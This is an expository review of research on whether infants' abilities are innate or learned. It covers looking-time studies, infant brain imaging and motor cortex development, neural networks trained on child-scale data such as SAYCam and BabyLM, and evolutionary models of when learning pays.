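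For any useful newborn behaviour, Byrnes wants to know whether babies really do it, whether they could already have learned it (perhaps in the womb), and which part of the brain produces it. Each of these can be hard to establish.

### What looking times can show

Babies cannot answer questions, so psychologists often measure how long they look at things. In a habituation experiment, they show a baby similar pictures until it loses interest, and then a different one. If the baby looks longer again, it has noticed a difference. In another common design, the baby sees an ordinary event and an apparently impossible one, such as one solid object passing through another. Researchers often interpret longer looking at the impossible event as surprise.

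When a baby looks longer at one thing than at another, this shows that the baby can tell them apart, but not how. For example, newborns look longer at an upright face than at an inverted one. They could have an innate idea of a face, or they could simply prefer top-heavy patterns, which would draw their eyes to faces without any knowledge of eyes or mouths. In 2004, Viola Macchi Cassia and colleagues found that newborns also prefer a scrambled face if most of its features are in the top half.

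Babies look longer at familiar things in some experiments and at new things in others. In the 1980s, researchers began testing whether babies could match the number of sounds they heard to a picture showing the same number of objects. In the first experiments, babies looked longer at the matching picture, but later experiments found no preference, or a preference for the picture that did not match. If researchers count either preference as success, they are more likely to find an effect by chance.

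### Core knowledge and number at birth

Spelke's core knowledge thesis holds that people are born with core systems for objects, agents, number and places. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core Knowledge*, write that each system has characteristic limits that let researchers recognise it in people of different ages and cultures and in other animals. The object system, for instance, treats an object as something that moves as a connected whole, follows an unbroken path and affects other objects only by touching them. These principles are much broader than concepts such as "snake" or "kin", but they are still knowledge about particular domains.

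Some of the evidence for the object system comes from newborns. When the middle of a moving rod is hidden behind a box, adults see one rod, not two short pieces. Alan Slater and colleagues reported in 1990 that four-month-olds also saw one rod, but newborns seemed to see two pieces. In 2006, however, Eloisa Valenza and colleagues found that newborns could see a single rod if it moved in visible jumps, which may suit their immature vision better. Newborns' failures may therefore have more to do with the display than with what they can understand. Newly hatched chicks can also recognise partly hidden objects.

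The best-known evidence for the number system in newborns is an experiment by Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009), in *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers*. The babies were 49 hours old on average. Each baby first heard two minutes of sequences in which a syllable repeated a fixed number of times, such as "tu-tu-tu-tu". The sounds then continued while the baby saw four pictures in turn. Two pictures had as many objects as each sequence had syllables, and two had a different number. The observers who timed how long the babies looked did not know which picture was on the screen.

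| Numbers compared | Babies who looked longer at the matching picture |
|---|---|
| 4 and 12 | 15 of 16 |
| 6 and 18 | 15 of 16 |
| 4 and 8 | 11 of 16, which could be due to chance |

Older children and adults also find numbers easier to tell apart when the ratio between them is larger. This sense becomes more precise with age. Six-month-olds can distinguish 8 from 16, a ratio of 2 to 1, and nine-month-olds can distinguish numbers in a ratio of 3 to 2.

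These babies had little opportunity to learn how sounds relate to pictures, so the result is good evidence for some evolved prior, but it is less clear that the prior concerns number. The researchers gave long and short sequences the same total duration, so the syllables came three times as fast in a sequence of 12 as in a sequence of 4. They also kept the size and spacing of the objects constant, so pictures with more objects had more coloured area. A baby who matched faster syllables to pictures with more coloured area would have passed the test. Inserm's *Neonates are able to make connections between space, time and number* (2014) describes a later experiment in which newborns linked number with length and duration, as they might if they began with a general sense of more and less.

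The result also rests on only 48 babies. The researchers excluded another 50, mostly for becoming fussy or falling asleep. Three of the four researchers also worked on the 2014 experiment. It is also puzzling that children have failed similar matching tests as late as age three or four. Izard and colleagues suggest that newborns do better because they notice fewer of the differences between sounds and pictures. If so, the ability is easiest to detect in newborns, who are least able to use it, and how it contributes to learning to count remains unclear.

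Newborns can make other matches that they cannot have learned from similar examples. *The emergence of the multisensory brain* describes an experiment in which newborns looked longer at the face of a monkey making a call when they could hear that call. Babies lose this ability by the end of their first year. Evolution is unlikely to have given human babies specific knowledge of monkey calls, so they probably start with a broader tendency to link sights and sounds with similar timing, which experience then narrows to human faces and voices.

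### Imitation and the preference for helpers

Larger studies have cast doubt on two famous findings about innate social abilities. In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues. A baby has never seen its own face, so to imitate a facial expression it would have to know which of its muscles produce the expression it sees. Many psychologists concluded that humans have an innate mechanism for imitation.

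In *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans* (2016), Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues tested 106 infants at one, three, six and nine weeks. They showed each baby eleven displays, nine of them human actions or sounds. When the researchers compared responses to an action with those to only a few other displays, as earlier studies had done, some babies seemed to imitate. The effect disappeared when they used the full set of comparisons, because babies were as likely to perform an action after seeing something else.

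Babies stick out their tongues most often at birth, and do so in response to many interesting things, including flashing lights and bursts of music. They would therefore do it more when watching a moving tongue than a dull display, even if they could not imitate. Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 data in 2017 and concluded that the babies had imitated tongue protrusion. *Individual differences in neonatal “imitation” fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020) calls that analysis statistically liberal and finds that babies' imitation scores did not predict their later social behaviour. In *Imitation* (2016), the psychologist Cecilia Heyes takes the 2016 results to mean that people learn to imitate. Parents often copy their babies' expressions, so babies could learn by connecting what they see with what they are doing.

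In 2007, Kiley Hamlin and colleagues showed babies a wooden shape with eyes that was struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. Offered both characters, all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Hamlin later argued that humans have an innate moral core. Some laboratories replicated the result but others could not, according to Universidad Javeriana's *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*.

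ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that jointly run the same experiment, then repeated the hill test with 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports results for the 567 who met the inclusion criteria, aged 5.5 to 10.5 months. Only 49.34% chose the helper, almost exactly what chance would produce. In a version where the characters pushed an object without eyes, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up, which also did not differ significantly from chance.

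The hill test was the most widely cited evidence that infants judge how others behave, but it can no longer support an innate moral sense. Babies might still prefer helpers in other situations, and the test may measure that preference poorly. Even a successful replication would not have ruled out learning, because the youngest babies had spent more than five months with people who helped them.

### Early responses in the visual cortex

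Brain scans, unlike looking times, can show which part of a baby's brain responds to a picture. But babies rarely stay still and attentive in a scanner, so the data are usually poor. In *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway*, Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used a new scanner coil designed for infants. They recruited 87 babies and obtained usable data from 52, aged two to nine months. Their main results came from 26 of these.

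The babies watched short films of faces, bodies, objects and scenes. The researchers used part of each baby's data to find the points in the brain that responded most to one category, and the rest to check whether the preference was consistent. One area responded most to faces, another to bodies and a third to scenes, all in roughly the same places as in adults. Separate data the researchers had collected with an older coil showed no such selectivity, so weak signals may explain some earlier failures to find face areas in infants.

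The result challenges Arcaro and Livingstone's view that face areas develop slowly in a part of the visual map that already responds more strongly to small, curved shapes. The films of objects contained more curved shapes than the films of faces, yet the face area responded more to faces. The evidence for the scene area is less clear, because that area responded about as strongly to the swirling patterns between films as to the scenes.

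Kosakowski and colleagues accept that a few months of experience might be enough to produce these areas. Studies with head-mounted cameras suggest that faces appear in about a quarter of what babies see in their first three months. Given Byrnes's estimate of waking time, babies would have seen faces for nearly 280 hours by then. The monkeys that grew up without seeing faces did not develop normal face patches, so this experience probably matters in humans too.

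Other measurements suggest that the categories appear gradually. In *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains*, Yan, Tung and colleagues (2024) placed electrodes on the scalps of 45 infants and showed them about four images a second. Every fifth image came from the same category, such as faces. If the brain distinguishes that category from the others, its electrical activity should contain a rhythm that repeats with every fifth image. The researchers found no such rhythm for faces at three to four months, but found one at four to six months. Rhythms for limbs and corridors appeared at six to eight months.

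This order fits what babies see, since hands appear in less than a tenth of their view in the first three months. It could also reflect an inherited timetable. But babies of six to eight months reacted to written characters as a category, which evolution cannot have prepared them to recognise. They could not read, so their brains must have responded to how similar the characters looked. Scalp recordings may miss weak or small responses, which could explain why Kosakowski and colleagues found selectivity in a group that included younger babies.

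O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this kind, *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*. They scanned 130 babies at around two months and had enough good data to analyse 101. They also analysed data from 44 babies at nine months and 17 adults. Everyone saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, birds, trees and shopping carts. The researchers left out faces to study categories for which people probably have no specialised mechanism.

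The researchers measured how similar the patterns of brain activity were for each pair of pictures. At two months, pictures from the same category already produced more similar patterns in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, than pictures from different categories. This remained true after the researchers accounted for size, colour, elongation and compactness. The same area also distinguished living from non-living things. Its correlation with an ideal division between the two was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults.

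The babies' activity patterns were more like those of an artificial network trained on images than those of the same network before training. This was true even when the network was trained without labels, so ordinary visual experience could in principle produce such patterns. But the network had seen far more images than a two-month-old, whose eyesight is still blurred. The resemblance also does not show that the babies' brains learned the same way. O'Doherty and colleagues leave open whether babies learn the categories in two months or are born with a cortex that can already distinguish them.

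In either case, infants are unlikely to have a specific innate idea of each category, since none of our ancestors needed to recognise a shopping cart. A cortex with broadly useful visual features could distinguish many categories it had never encountered. Comparing premature and full-term babies may help show how much experience contributes. The researchers counted age from the due date, so premature babies had more visual experience than full-term babies of the same official age. If experience builds the categories, they should be more developed in the premature babies. The study included 29 premature babies at two months, but the researchers have not yet published this comparison.

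### Whether a newborn's cortex can control its behaviour

Even if a newborn's cortex contains useful knowledge, the baby can act on it only if the cortex can influence movement. In *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) argue that a newborn's cortex cannot do this, because the brainstem produces the baby's movements, including those of the eyes and head, and cortical control begins to emerge at around three to six months.

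Their clearest evidence comes from animals. Electrical stimulation of the motor cortex does not move a rat's limbs until the rat is about 25 days old. In kittens less than 60 days old, stimulation produced movement at 5% of the sites tested, compared with about 67% in those 81 to 90 days old. Before it can produce movement, the motor cortex behaves like a sensory area. In young rats, its cells fire just after a limb moves, in response to the sensation. By contrast, stimulating a region of the midbrain can already move the forelimbs of one-week-old rats.

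Human babies cannot take part in experiments like these, but strokes provide some evidence. A stroke in an adult's motor cortex often causes immediate paralysis, while a similar stroke around birth usually produces no obvious disability for at least six months. The order of events in brain development is also similar across mammals, so Blumberg and Adolph see no reason to expect humans to differ.

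Blumberg and Adolph apply this argument to several claims about what babies know. Researchers once took newborns' ability to distinguish lines at different angles as proof that newborns were using the visual cortex, but cells in the midbrain and even the retina can also respond selectively to angle. In three-month-olds, parts of the cortex respond to changes in number, but Blumberg and Adolph think it implausible that those parts control where the baby looks. Either the looking times are misleading, or structures below the cortex produce the behaviour.

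Aslin, Fox and colleagues object in *Multiple pathways to developmental continuity in infant cognition* that most of this evidence comes from rodents and none of it directly shows that the human cortex cannot control eye movements. They also point out that babies' behaviour often agrees with recordings from their cortex. For instance, newborns look longer at face-like patterns, and electrical recordings suggest that their cortex distinguishes these patterns too. But the behaviour and recordings would also agree if structures below the cortex recognised the patterns and sent signals to the cortex, so this agreement does not show which part of the brain directs the eyes.

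Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, propose that the cortex has a weak influence from the start, which grows steadily over the first year. They add that adult thinking also involves structures below the cortex. Judging number, for example, activates some of these structures as well as the parietal cortex. A behaviour that starts in the brainstem could therefore be an early form of an adult ability.

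Blumberg and Adolph's *Infant action and cognition* (2023) answers the point about rodents with experiments on macaques, whose motor cortex also begins to produce movement late in development. But the evidence from humans is less certain. In their first article, they wrote that magnetic stimulation of a newborn's motor cortex causes movement, but in their reply they wrote that it activates the arm muscles without moving the arm. They also acknowledge finding no study in any species that used cortical stimulation to determine when the cortex begins to control the eyes. This is a serious gap because so much infant research relies on looking.

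If Blumberg and Adolph are right, newborn behaviour fits Byrnes's division of the brain well, but it does not show that the cortex learns from scratch. A cortex that cannot influence movement would be useless at first whatever it contained, and it would have had months of sensory input by the time it gained control of movement. The innate knowledge that Spelke proposes could be below the cortex, or in the cortex but not yet able to affect behaviour. Scans of newborns' cortical responses would be more informative here than further tests of where newborns look.

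### Finding words in two minutes of speech

Infant studies can also measure learning directly. Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport (1996), in *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants*, studied how babies might find word boundaries, since speakers rarely pause between words. Babies could use the fact that syllables follow one another more predictably within a word than across a boundary. In "pretty baby", for example, "ty" often follows "pre", but many different syllables can follow "ty".

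The researchers invented four three-syllable words, including "bidaku", "padoti" and "golabu", and had a speech synthesiser repeat them in random order for two minutes without pauses or changes in tone. No word ever followed itself. The only clue to the boundaries was therefore the transitional probability, which is the chance that one syllable follows another:

P(B | A) = number of times A is followed by B ÷ number of times A occurs

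The probability that one syllable would follow another was 1 within a word, since "bi" was always followed by "da". At the end of a word it was about 1/3, because any of the other three words could come next. The researchers then compared how long babies listened to words and to "part-words", which joined the end of one word to the start of another. Part-words had also occurred in the stream, so babies could not tell them from words simply because they were new. The 24 babies in this test listened for an average of 6.77 seconds to words and 7.60 seconds to part-words. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it meant that the babies had learned something about the sequence in two minutes.

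The babies had heard the words more often than the part-words, so they might have been counting whole sequences rather than tracking probabilities. In 1998 the same researchers made some words more common than others to compare words and part-words that had occurred equally often, and babies still told them apart.

Infants also show this kind of learning with tones and shapes. Saffran and colleagues found in 1999 that eight-month-olds could find groups of notes in a stream of tones. Natasha Kirkham and colleagues reported in 2002 that babies as young as two months could learn which coloured shapes followed one another. A 2011 study by Hermann Bulf and colleagues found that newborns could do this too when the sequence contained four shapes, but not when it contained six. A learning rule that needs no information about words, music or shapes can evidently work on all three.

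Separate parts of the brain could each do the same calculation on their own input, so success in several domains does not show that one mechanism is responsible. Noam Siegelman and Ram Frost found in 2015 that adults who were good at learning patterns in sounds were not reliably better at learning patterns in shapes. This result could fit with cortical uniformity, since different areas might use the same rule with different settings and input, or with evolved modularity, if each specialised mechanism had its own way of learning statistics.

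Tracking syllables is also only a small part of understanding a language. The babies could already divide speech into syllables, an ability they may have inherited or learned earlier. The invented words were all the same length, and when Elizabeth Johnson and Michael Tyler mixed two- and three-syllable words in 2010, babies of five and a half and eight months failed to pick them out. Natural speech offers other clues, such as stress and pauses, but a child must also learn what words mean and how grammar combines them. Fast statistical learning helps explain how a general learner could begin this task, but it does not show that such a learner could finish it without more specific guidance.

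## Artificial learners trained on the experience of a child or a newborn animal

Picking words out of two minutes of synthetic speech, as the babies did, is only a small part of learning a language. To test how much more general learning can achieve, researchers can train a general-purpose artificial learner on roughly the data that a child or young animal receives and see what it acquires. If it acquires an ability without built-in knowledge of the subject, that ability does not require such knowledge. The brain might still have the knowledge, because natural selection can favour animals that do not have to spend time learning. If the artificial learner fails, the ability may require innate knowledge, but the learner may also have a worse learning rule than the brain, or lack information that an animal gets by touching things and moving around.

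The learners in most of these experiments are neural networks whose connection strengths start out random. They still have inductive biases, as the no free lunch theorems imply, but these are very general, such as a tendency to build complicated features out of simple ones. None is specific to faces or nouns.

### Learning from a child's head camera

SAYCam is a collection of videos from cameras that three young children wore on their heads, usually for an hour or two a week. *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (Vong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used 61 hours of video from one of them, recorded when the child was 6 to 25 months old. This footage contains 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed utterances, and covers about 1% of the child's waking hours.

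The model has two networks. One turns a video frame into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for an utterance. Training adjusts both networks so that a frame and the words spoken at that moment produce similar lists, while frames and words from different moments produce dissimilar ones. This is learning by association, and the same rule could link other kinds of data.

To test the model, the researchers gave it a word such as "ball" and four frames, only one of which showed a ball. It chose correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A version trained on randomly re-paired frames and utterances scored 26.7%, so the model's success depended on which words went with which scenes. CLIP, a similar model trained on 400 million captioned images, scored 66.7%. On pictures of single objects against white backgrounds, which look quite unlike the child's home, the child's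 model scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%.

Some of the mistakes suggest what the model lacked. It did badly on "hand" because the adults mostly mentioned hands while the child was playing with sand, so it linked the word with sand. A child could follow an adult's gesture, or assume that two different words have different meanings. Some psychologists think this assumption is innate. Vong and colleagues accept that such aids may improve learning, but argue that a child could make real progress in learning words without them.

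Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, studied what networks could learn about vision from the videos without words or labels. They trained networks separately on each child's recordings, with 194 hours from one child and about 140 from each of the others. Their most successful method trained a network to produce similar representations of altered versions of the same image. They then kept the network fixed and tested how useful its representations were for nine tasks, including recognising objects and places, in most cases by training a simple classifier on them.

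On average, the networks did 65% to 70% as well as one trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million photographs, while a network with random connections did 19% as well. A convolutional network, which has a built-in bias towards patterns among neighbouring pixels, had no clear advantage over transformers that had to learn even how the parts of an image were arranged.

The networks had more trouble separating objects from their backgrounds. When another kind of network had to fill in the bottom half of a picture, it could usually continue an object's colour and rough outline, but it could not give a dog plausible legs. Orhan and Lake leave open whether more video would solve these problems or whether a learner needs a built-in bias towards objects, as Spelke proposes. They expect more data to help, since all 472 hours amount to only about 40 days of waking life. But the average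 score was 69.7% for the best single child and only 70.2% when the three children's videos were combined, so more video of the same kind may not be enough.

In both studies, the recordings also depended on the children's behaviour, because the camera turned with the child's head. If circuits below the cortex draw a baby's eyes towards faces and movement, they have already influenced the recordings. The results are therefore better evidence that the cortex doesn't need innate categories than that a child doesn't need innate guidance about where to look.

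### Raising chicks and networks in the same room

Experimenters can control everything a chick has ever seen. In 2013, Justin Wood reported raising newly hatched chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one that turned through a limited range of angles on a screen. In their second week, the chicks had to choose between this object and an unfamiliar one. They recognised their own object even from angles they had never seen.

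Donsuk Lee, Pranav Gujarathi and Wood then built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine and recorded what a simulated chick would see as it moved around. In 2021, they reported that convolutional networks trained on these images could also recognise the object from new angles. In 2023, Lalit Pandey, Samantha Wood and Justin Wood obtained the same result with transformers, which learned by treating images close together in time as views of the same thing. Real chicks seem to use a similar cue. In a 2018 study by Wood and Wood, chicks raised with objects that changed abruptly instead of moving smoothly had difficulty recognising them from new angles.

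These networks only sorted images, whereas a chick has to decide what to approach. In 2024, Manju Garimella and colleagues put several kinds of network in control of simulated chicks and raised real and simulated chicks with one object in front of one background. All the real chicks later recognised the object against new backgrounds, but none of the simulated ones did.

The networks trained on children's videos had a similar weakness, so an evolved prior may help brains separate objects from backgrounds. Such a prior would concern objects in general, like the principles in Spelke's object system. A better learning rule could also explain the difference between brains and the networks. In either case, the experiment cannot show what the human cortex contains, because birds do not have a six-layered neocortex.

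### How a network can divide itself into specialised parts

In 2022, Katharina Dobs and colleagues used artificial networks to test whether learning could produce the specialised areas of the adult brain, which can look like evidence of evolved design. They trained one network to recognise individual faces and another to recognise object categories, and found that the features each learned were poorly suited to the other's task. They then trained a single network on both tasks without reserving any part of it for either.

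This network did about as well as the two separate ones, and units in its later layers had come to specialise in either faces or objects. When the researchers disabled the units that mattered most for faces, the network became much worse at recognising faces but lost less of its ability to recognise objects. Disabling the units that mattered most for objects had the opposite effect. Other kinds of image also led to some specialisation, but the amount varied.

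Damage to part of a general learner can therefore cause something like face blindness, so when an adult loses a single ability after a brain injury, the loss does not show that the ability had its own evolved mechanism. The result is less useful for explaining the case of Adam, the boy injured at one day old, because his remaining cortex had years in which to learn about faces. The researchers also determined what the network learned by giving it the correct name for every face and object. The result also doesn't explain why the face area lies in the same place in most people, because the network's units had no positions corresponding to locations in the cortex.

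Some specialisation may not require learning. In 2021, Seungdae Baek and colleagues found units that responded selectively to faces in a convolutional network with random connections, and Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found units in such a network that responded most strongly to particular numbers of dots. As in Byrnes's account of granule cells, a few random combinations happen to be useful. A newborn's brain could therefore contain cells that respond to faces or numbers even if evolution had not selected for such cells.

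### Grammar from 100 million words or fewer

The linguist Noam Chomsky has argued since the 1960s that children hear too little to work out the grammar of their language without innate rules. This is called the poverty of the stimulus argument. For example, English speakers turn "The man who is tall is happy" into a question by moving the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. A child who had heard only simple questions could just as well conclude that the first "is" moves, and would then say "Is the man who tall is happy?"

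*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates that at most about two in a thousand sentences spoken to children would help them rule out the wrong rule. Children still learn the right one between the ages of about three and five. Chomsky inferred that they are born with language-specific constraints that exclude rules like the wrong one.

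Large language models learn grammar without such constraints, but they usually train on trillions of words. Yang and colleagues use a range of 10 to 50 million words for what a child has heard by age five. The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, therefore limits training data in its main categories to 100 million words or, in a smaller version, 10 million.

BLiMP, a test used to score entrants' models, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that each differ in one point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score nearly 90%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives the best scores as 81% for a model trained on 10 million words and 86% for one trained on 100 million. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*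 (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some entries were comparable on this test to a version of Meta's Llama with 70 billion parameters. The approach also works outside English. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives leading scores of 82% in Dutch and 79% in Chinese on similar tests in May 2026, both for models trained on 50 million words.

These scores show that a general learner can learn more than a little grammar from as much language as a child hears. But BLiMP mostly covers constructions that are common in ordinary language. Yang and colleagues made a harder test from constructions that linguists cite as evidence for innate rules. For example, English speakers can ask "Who do you want to laugh?" but not "Who do you wanna laugh?", and children make this distinction by about the age of four without being taught it.

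Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2, a small language model, scored 65% on the harder test after training on 10 million words. It did barely better than chance at forming questions, and training on 50 million words did not help. Yang and colleagues built three inductive biases into their models, two specific to language and one general. The biases improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the difficult constructions.

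The comparison with children is unfair because each side has advantages the other lacks. A model gets text already divided into words and, under the current rules, can go through all of it ten times. A child hears each sentence once, but can see what people are talking about and ask questions. Bazin and colleagues also found that replacing speech to children with Wikipedia articles made no consistent difference to the models. They think this shows the models work differently from children, though both kinds of text may contain the same evidence about grammar.

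Bazin and colleagues conclude that BabyLM has neither refuted the poverty of the stimulus argument nor proved that innate rules are necessary. But the argument now has much less support from grammar as a whole and depends more on a few rare constructions.

### Languages that humans supposedly cannot learn

Chomsky also objects that language models would learn languages that humans cannot learn as easily as real ones. In 2023, he and two co-authors called the models "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If that is right, a model's success with English does not show that it learns as a child does.

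In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested the objection by training GPT-2 from scratch on English and on altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words of every sentence, either at random or in a fixed order for each sentence length. Others reversed all or part of a sentence. In a third group, the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural came four words after the verb, so the model had to learn a counting rule.

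The researchers measured perplexity, which shows how uncertain a model is about what comes next. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. GPT-2 learned ordinary English most easily and had the most trouble with random shuffling, followed by the fixed shuffles. The differences from ordinary English were much smaller for reversal and counting. GPT-2 learned the counting rule, but less well than the natural one.

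A wider test found little evidence of the preference for real languages. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, applied the same method to nine languages, including Finnish, Hebrew and Russian. The natural version was easier in only 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give, and most of the differences were small. English with every sentence reversed was slightly easier than the original. Ziv and colleagues divided the text into words differently from Kallini and colleagues and changed some training settings, which may explain part of the disagreement. But a preference that depends on such details is unlikely to explain why human languages have the forms they do.

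Changes in word order seem to affect larger models even less. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed shuffle raised perplexity by 58% for GPT-2 but by only 17% for a model with 14 billion parameters. Reversing part of each sentence raised it by 10% for GPT-2 and 3% for the larger model. However, the larger model had already been trained on ordinary language, so its task was more like learning a code for a familiar language than learning a first language.

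People can learn some "impossible" rules too. In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers real rules of Italian and invented ones, including one that depended on counting words. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), which shares authors with the study by Kallini and colleagues, points out that the participants learned the invented rules about as quickly and accurately as the real ones. But activity in Broca's area, a language area in the frontal lobe, increased only as they learned the real rules. The adults may therefore have learned the invented rules differently, perhaps as puzzles, in which case the study would not show that a child could acquire them as part of a first language.

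The same article argues that learning a language requires some innate biases, but that these can be flexible and useful for other tasks. One candidate is a preference for patterns among words that are close together. *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs* (2026) notes that the altered languages that are hardest for models are those that disrupt such patterns. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) instead attributes the difficulty to these languages being more complex or random, which would make them hard for almost any learner.

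A model that can learn reversed English still learns English when trained on it, so the objection does not show that learning a real language requires innate rules. The objection is stronger against the claim that these models explain why human languages resemble one another. However, learners' biases may not fully explain those resemblances, because history and the needs of communication also shape languages.

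### What adults bring to a new video game

Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 how much people rely on prior knowledge when they learn something new. They designed a simple video game with ladders to climb, dangers to avoid and a key to collect, and gave players no instructions. People usually finished it in about two minutes.

The researchers then changed how the game looked without changing its rules. One version replaced the pictures with plain coloured blocks, so nothing resembled a ladder or a key. Other versions made it hard to see which parts of the screen were objects, or made things that behaved alike look different. When the researchers removed all these cues at once, people took more than 20 minutes. General expectations, for example that objects matter and that similar-looking things behave alike, helped players more than knowing what a particular object was for.

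A learning algorithm with no previous experience needed about four million actions, equivalent to 37 hours of play, to learn a game of this kind, while people needed about 3,000 actions. Disguising what the objects were for made little difference to the algorithm, because it started with no information about their uses.

The players' prior knowledge need not have been innate, since all of them had years of experience before the game began. They must have learned what keys are for, because keys are too recent for humans to have evolved knowledge of them. Their expectations about objects could be innate, or they could have formed in infancy from watching and handling things. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by training a network on a long period of ordinary visual experience, then testing whether it learns the original game faster than the disguised one.

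Even in the disguised game, people needed only about a hundredth of the algorithm's playing time. A better learning rule in the brain could explain this, but so could knowledge that the disguise did not remove. Players still expected the keys they pressed to control something on the screen, and they knew that games usually have a goal.

### Where machines still need more data

How much more data machines need than children depends on the task. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, the report on the first competition, estimates that large language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many words as a child hears. Most of those words are unnecessary for learning common grammar. *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) reports the results of two small models on a wider range of tests in the 2026 competition. The models were trained on 10 million words, about the least that a five-year-old is likely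 to have heard.

| Test | Score from guessing | GPT-2 | Looped GPT-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence (BLiMP) | 50% | 65% | 71% |
| Basic knowledge of the world (EWoK) | 50% | 51% | 49% |
| Applying what is true of a category to a new member (COMPS) | 50% | 52% | 51% |
| Keeping track of what is in each of several boxes | 20% | 19% | 16% |

The models learned some grammar from this much text, but did no better than chance, or barely better, on the other three tests. Young children know a good deal about where things are and how they behave, but they learn much of it by seeing and handling objects. The models' poor scores may therefore result more from learning from text alone than from a bad learning rule.

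Machines also need a great deal of data before they can learn a new task from a few examples. Large language models can do this from examples in their instructions, without any change to their connections. Charpentier and colleagues found that models trained on the competition's limited data could not do it reliably. They cite evidence that the necessary circuits develop only after a model has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Large models therefore learn quickly only after long training, whereas a child can learn from a few examples after hearing far less language.

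The child's advantage may come partly from innate knowledge and partly from years of seeing, touching and acting. A convincing test would train a network on everything a five-year-old has experienced and compare its abilities with the child's. SAYCam has far too little data for this. Its longest set of recordings from one child lasts 194 hours, while a five-year-old has been awake for more than 20,000.

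## Evolutionary models, selection experiments and comparisons between species

If a child's cortex begins with little useful knowledge, natural selection must have produced a brain that has to learn skills it could have inherited instead. Biologists have used mathematical models, breeding experiments and comparisons between species to find out when selection would produce such a brain, and whether its learning would be general or suited to one kind of task.

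### When learning pays

An animal can act on instinct at once, but it makes mistakes first if it has to learn. The biologist David Stephens showed in 1991 that whether learning is worth these mistakes in a changing environment depends on when the change happens. Many biologists had thought that a changing environment was enough to make learning worthwhile.

| | Conditions stay the same during one life | Conditions keep changing during one life |
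|---|---|---|
| **Each generation meets the same conditions** | Fixed behaviour, since genes can supply the answer | Fixed behaviour that suits the average |
| **Each generation meets different conditions** | Learning | Fixed behaviour, since yesterday's lesson is out of date |

Zador's fruit-eater must learn where the local groves are. It belongs in the lower left of the table because the groves differ from one animal's home to another's but do not move.

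Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested a related model on fruit flies that had to choose where to lay their eggs. They varied how often the same choice was best from one generation to the next, and how reliably a fly's own experience indicated the best choice. For example, if a fly that always chooses orange is right in 60% of generations, and a fly that learns from a bitter taste marking the worse place is right 90% of the time, selection favours learning. If the two figures are swapped, selection favours the instinctive preference for orange.

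Aimee Dunlap did this work for a doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009). The thesis reports that after 30 generations, the combination of the two quantities, rather than change alone, determined where learning evolved.

Learning can also evolve in a constant environment. In one experiment in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003), the same fruit was the right choice in every generation, and the flies still became better learners. Learning the same thing each generation can help a population whose instincts have not yet adapted to its environment, even if a fixed preference would eventually work as well.

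### General or special learning

These models explain why an animal would learn, but an animal could meet the same conditions with one general mechanism or several special ones. *The Evolution of Learning* (Chalmers, 1990) simulated the choice between them by evolving the learning rule itself. Each genome was a string of 35 bits that encoded a formula for changing the strength of a connection. The formula could use the activity of the two neurons it joined, the correct answer and the connection's current strength. The networks started with random connections, so a genome could succeed only if its formula made them learn.

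Chalmers scored each formula on a set of simple classification tasks, bred from the highest scorers for 1,000 generations, then tested the best formula on ten tasks that had not been used to evolve it. Guessing would score 50%.

| Tasks during evolution | Score on those tasks | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.7% | 53% |
| 20 | 92.3% | 91.9% |

With a single task, simulated evolution produced a learning rule that was nearly useless for other tasks. About ten tasks were enough to produce a general rule. In two of the first ten runs with 20 tasks, evolution rediscovered the delta rule, which engineers already used. The delta rule changes a connection in proportion to the error and the activity of the sending neuron, as backpropagation does in the last layer of a network.

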